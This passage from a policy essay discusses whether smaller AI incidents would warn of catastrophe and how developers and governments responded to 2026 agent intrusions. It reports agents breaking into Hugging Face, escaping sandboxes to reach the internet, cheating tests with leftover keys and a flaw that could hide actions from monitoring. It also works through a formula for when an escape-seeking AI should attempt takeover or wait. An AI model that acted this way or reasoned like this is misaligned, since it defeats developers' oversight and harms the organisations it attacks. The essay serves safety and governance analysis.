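Most people could do nothing useful about the Hugging Face attack, so a notice sent to every phone would have caused worry without making anyone safer. A public web page and direct messages to security teams would have reached those who could act. Warning the whole public would be more useful if agents were disrupting hospitals or payments, because households might then need to keep some cash or know another way to reach a doctor.

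### Objections to an advisory

Without a reference rate, any probability in the advisory would be largely a guess. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting wanted forecasts to come from tested models, and no such model exists for AI catastrophes. The advisory should state that nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe. But a company can justify cheap precautions without an exact figure. If replacing passwords costs $5,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss, it is worth doing if the chance of that loss is above 0.5%. When attackers may still hold working passwords, the chance of another intrusion is plausibly higher than that. Stopping all use of AI agents for a week would require much better evidence.

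Developers may also object that reports contain commercial secrets. An advisory would need to include what kind of system the agents entered, how they got in and whether the route was still open, but not the model's weights or training methods. American airlines already share safety reports after removing identifying details. This would be harder with AI because so few companies train frontier models that readers could probably guess which one was involved, and developers might then report less willingly. Mandatory reporting reduces that problem only if the penalty is large enough to deter developers from withholding reports.

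Publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw could also help attackers use it, so the issuer should tell the affected organisations first and explain the flaw publicly after they have fixed it. In the meantime, it could publish the precautions without the technical reason for them. However, an organisation that nobody thought to contact would then have less information than it needs to protect itself.

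If there were too many notices, people would stop reading them. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where staff already have to check large numbers of automatic alerts. False alarms may also make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings, though the evidence is mixed. Issuing a notice whenever an AI agent breaks a rule could produce hundreds a day. Issuing one only when an agent breaks into an outside organisation would have produced a handful in 2026, few enough for a security team to read each one. If break-ins became common, the issuer would have to raise the threshold, as earthquake agencies do when they ignore small tremors. It would also have to publish the total number of break-ins separately, so that the higher threshold did not hide the increase.

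## Whether smaller AI incidents would come first, and be acted on

People who hope that a warning shot would prompt action in time are assuming that recognisable smaller events would come before an AI catastrophe and that people would respond to them well. Even if such events came first, people might not respond well. TEPCO, for example, did not act on the Blayais flood in the 11 years before Fukushima.

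### Reasons to expect early failures

The scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed is useful only if loss of control develops in stages, with time for officials to intervene between them. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a summary of policy work by an organisation that tests AI models, also treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It warns that officials have to act without a shared understanding of the term.

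Today's models have uneven abilities. A model that can find an unknown software flaw may still misjudge whether anyone is watching, or whether the company it is attacking is real. Developers also run each model an enormous number of times, so a harmful tendency has many chances to appear before any model is capable of causing a catastrophe. The intrusions of 2026 fit this account, since the agents were skilled enough to break into companies but left plenty of evidence.

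Stages help only if observers can tell which one they are in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places a group of recent incidents at Level 2 of the scale. Yet it reports five of the seven indicators among those incidents, and one of the conditions for Level 3 is the presence of two or more indicators together.

### Reasons for a capable system to wait

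An AI system whose goal was to escape human control would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in 2014. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system than the one they should fear most. Stopping the weaker system would then be weak evidence that they could stop the stronger one. *what convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that development could pass a point of no return while people were content and noticed nothing wrong.

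Whether waiting makes sense depends on what the system expects to happen to it. Suppose it has a 10% chance of escaping control if it tries now and a 90% chance if it waits a year (the figures are invented), and that failure and replacement are equally bad for its goals. If r is the chance that developers replace it during that year, it should try now when

p(now) > (1 − r) × p(later)

which here means when r is above 89%. Developers replace most leading models within a year, so an early attempt could make sense, and nine in ten such attempts would fail, probably in view of the developers. But if the system expected its successor to share its goals, replacement would cost it little and it should wait. A system that overestimates its chances might also try too early.

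Nobody knows whether successive models would share goals in this way. In July 2026, some agents used keys that earlier agents had left behind, but they did so to cheat in a test, not to pursue a plan that would outlast it. Their behaviour is evidence that current agents do not always wait for a safe moment, but it is weaker evidence about systems that can plan further ahead.

The two accounts make different predictions:

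| What to observe | If failures develop gradually | If capable systems wait |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of failures as models improve | Rises in steps | Stays low, then jumps |
| Misbehaviour in tests the model recognises | Falls when training removes the cause | Falls once the model recognises the test |
| Misbehaviour in tests it does not recognise | Falls by a similar amount | Falls much less |
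| After developers correct a failure | Later models improve too | Later models hide it better |

Comparing how a model behaves in tests it recognises and tests it doesn't is the most practical of these, because testers can do it before anything serious happens. If a model behaved well in all of 3,000 disguised runs, testers could be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour was below 0.1%, provided it had not recognised the runs as tests. That is harder to ensure with each new model. The conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra don't establish that it was concealing anything, because they could have other explanations.

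A fall in reported incidents would be weaker evidence still, because it could mean that monitoring had failed. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw in OpenAI's systems that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though only a few cases had become public.

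### Misuse, accidents and takeovers

Misuse is likely to give some warning, because attackers differ in skill and the less capable have no reason to wait for the most capable. Hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, long before AI agents could help. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which an AI agent did most of the work. A series of increasingly large attacks on infrastructure would not be surprising. With biological weapons, however, the first event anyone notices could be the catastrophe, because a failed attempt may leave no trace and a successful one can spread far beyond what its maker intended.

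Accidents should also have precursors if the same fault produces both small and large failures, as at Washington's airport. But a new model can fail in a new way, and a company that connects it to thousands of systems at once may not see a small failure first. Precursors are least certain for a deliberate takeover, because the AI might suppress them.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms would gradually weaken society until it could no longer recover from a shock. These harms would come first, but perhaps none would stand out as a warning.

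### Eight conditions for a warning shot

Campaigners for a halt to frontier AI development have proposed eight conditions that an event must meet to lead to an effective response. The attack on Hugging Face meets some of them:

| Condition | What it requires | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens at all | Met |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent a catastrophe | Probably met |
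| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weak, as nobody came to physical harm |
| Sudden | Its effects come within a short time | Met; the intrusion took about three days |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need convincing | Partly met; it surprised one of the outside investigators |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Met; OpenAI confirmed it |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Partly met |
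| Available response | A workable policy already has advocates | Partly met |

Even if an event had an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, independently of the others, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. Ten such events would give an 84% chance that at least one did, if the events were independent of each other. Gradual failure therefore makes warnings more likely, but the events would not be independent. Each one that people ignored would make the next less surprising, and so less effective as a warning.

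The campaigners doubt that an AI-assisted pandemic would work as a warning shot, mainly because investigators might never establish AI's part in it. Investigators still disagree about how COVID-19 began. A developer might find incriminating conversations in its records, but only if it had kept them and the culprit had used its model rather than one running on a private computer.

The pessimistic verdict may be right, but COVID-19 suggests that the main obstacle is turning suspicion into policy rather than attribution. People can believe in a cause without proof, and polls in 2023 found that about two-thirds of Americans thought the virus had probably come from a laboratory. Even so, research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025, according to *Will there be warning shots?*, although the United States was moving to stop funding it.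 A foiled plot might also be easier to attribute than an outbreak, since police could seize the suspect's computer.

Military uses of AI are unlikely to arrive suddenly or provoke a backlash. The US military has built up its Maven targeting system since 2017, and about 80,000 people now use it. Ukraine's forces credit robots with reducing their casualties by up to 30%, which gives other armies a reason to buy them. A shock can even speed up a race between countries. Less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed a law that put large sums into American science education.

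That verdict is too general, because a backlash against a weapon is possible. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 14 months, after campaigners had drawn attention to the civilians that mines killed and maimed. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and they include the countries that matter most for AI.

The campaigners expect people to respond to attacks on infrastructure by improving defences, without restricting AI development. A 2021 case supports them. In May of that year criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the shutdown led to shortages and panic buying. Three weeks later the federal government ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks, but the order did not address the attackers' tools.

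Whether that counts as failure depends on the aim. People who think only a halt can prevent catastrophe will see better-protected pipelines as a distraction, while those more worried about misuse could reasonably call the same response a success. The Hugging Face attack differed from all these cases because the developer's own agents carried it out, so attention turned to how developers train and contain their models.

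### Which disasters led to agreements

Past disasters have led to very different international responses:

| Event | International response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews of nuclear plants | 3 years |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals (the Montreal Protocol) | 2 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions, on notification and assistance | 5 months |
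| SARS, 2003 | Binding revision of the International Health Regulations | 2 years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | 6 months |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, adopted in 2025 | 5 years |

A common explanation is that international agreements follow a disaster when five things are in place: a trusted institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, governments with an interest in cooperating, and a solution that is ready to use. Chernobyl fits this explanation well. Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency had also published voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on accident notification and emergency assistance, the subjects of the two conventions adopted in 1986. But those conventions only cover what countries should do after an accident. Countries did not adopt a binding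 convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994.

Despite its reputation, the ozone case shows that governments can act before a problem's cause is certain and its solution complete. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet proved that industrial chemicals caused the ozone hole, and the strongest evidence came from flights over Antarctica that month. Substitutes for many uses were still years from the market. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had come to support international limits in 1986 but did not commit to stopping production until 1988.

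Adopting an international agreement may achieve little by itself. The Pandemic Agreement, for example, could not take effect until governments had agreed an annex on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and 60 countries had ratified it.

With only six cases and five conditions, some combination of conditions will almost always fit the cases. "Governments with an interest in cooperating" also nearly describes the result. The comparison is better evidence that preparation speeds up a response than that any one condition is essential.

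Three Mile Island is probably the closest parallel to the July attack. It harmed few people if any, its cause was clear, and most of the consequences stayed within one country. It produced no treaty, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had authority over every American plant. Within weeks, the other operating reactors from the same manufacturer shut down under the commission's orders until their owners had made changes. American AI developers have no regulator with that power.

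*Will there be warning shots?* also notes that AI developers can retrain a model until it misbehaves less often, but usually cannot say which part of it was at fault. By contrast, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable cause to particular wires and materials, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Much of the fault in the AI incidents of 2026 was easier to trace, because it lay in servers and tests that engineers could inspect.

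### How developers responded in 2026

OpenAI slowed its own training first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and the agents found ways to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. This was a better response than the two-day halt in early July, because the company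 tested its repairs before restarting. But The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes for the separate flaws they had found.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also dropped, at least for a time, the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

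A letter from AI company employees called for slower development in July, and the head of Anthropic did too in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that safety work needed time to keep up with AI progress, which had been very rapid since about the summer. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model from November until at least January. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

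Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, so the delay is only indirect evidence that people act on incidents. It is also partial, as smaller research runs continue (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026), though Amodei has said he will extend it if security is not good enough by January.

The 14-day wait is short. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, the wait would take up about 12% of each cycle. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would take up half to three-quarters of the same cycle.

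Sceptics doubt that outsiders can check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for the original training date and the new one, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, before its shares went on sale. A false statement to investors could have legal consequences, so the company is unlikely to have invented the delay, but the disclosure does not show how much the delay slowed progress.

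In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company might benefit from rules that hold back its rivals. That is a reason to have somebody else set the pace, but it doesn't imply that the danger is invented. Amodei himself says only a law can ensure that every company complies.

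OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The thresholds for these limits might use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Officials could check this number, as they can check an earthquake's magnitude. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in the tools they have and in how likely they are to break rules.

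### What binds anyone

Governments responded less forcefully. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Like the 1986 convention on notification, such a channel could help in an emergency, but it does not prevent incidents.

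The investigations have more legal weight because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents. However, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), from Axios, reports that the commission's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the breach in September.

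| Measure | Who can enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Only OpenAI | Ended in August |
| OpenAI's September training pause | Only OpenAI | Ended on 1 October |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra's October release | Only OpenAI | Announced in September; no outside body required it |
| Anthropic's training delay | Only Anthropic | Due to last until at least January 2027 |
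| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Only Anthropic | Experimental |
| White House accord | Nobody; it is voluntary | Signed in September |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Announced in September |
| FTC inquiry | The FTC, which can demand evidence | Confirmed in September |
| California and New York reporting laws | The states | California's in force; New York's from January 2027 |

The two state laws are the only measures here that place lasting legal duties on developers, and the states passed both before the July attack. As of early December 2026, companies had changed their plans within weeks of an incident but could reverse those changes just as quickly. Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions, and Congress may still act. Countries adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl, but that disaster had contaminated much of Europe.

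### Exaggerating weak signals

People who expect a warning shot to bring about the policies they want have a reason to exaggerate ambiguous evidence, or even to cause an incident. Causing one would put people at risk and, if discovered, would discredit later, true warnings. Exaggeration is more tempting and can do similar damage more slowly. *what convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* treats a model that occasionally writes insecure code as a poor example of a warning, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code among their evidence.

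Developers may have the opposite incentive, to describe a serious failure as a configuration error. People could distort the British test results in either direction by citing only one of two true findings, that AI agents acted against real people or organisations in 8% of runs, or that five of the seven models never did. A fair account would give both figures and explain that the testers had switched off the usual filters.

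It would also help to decide what a result means before anyone sees it. California set its earthquake levels in advance. An AI developer could similarly publish the rate of intrusions that would make it delay the next training run, and the lower rate at which it would resume. Outside evaluators could then check the developer's decision against those rates, whatever the result.
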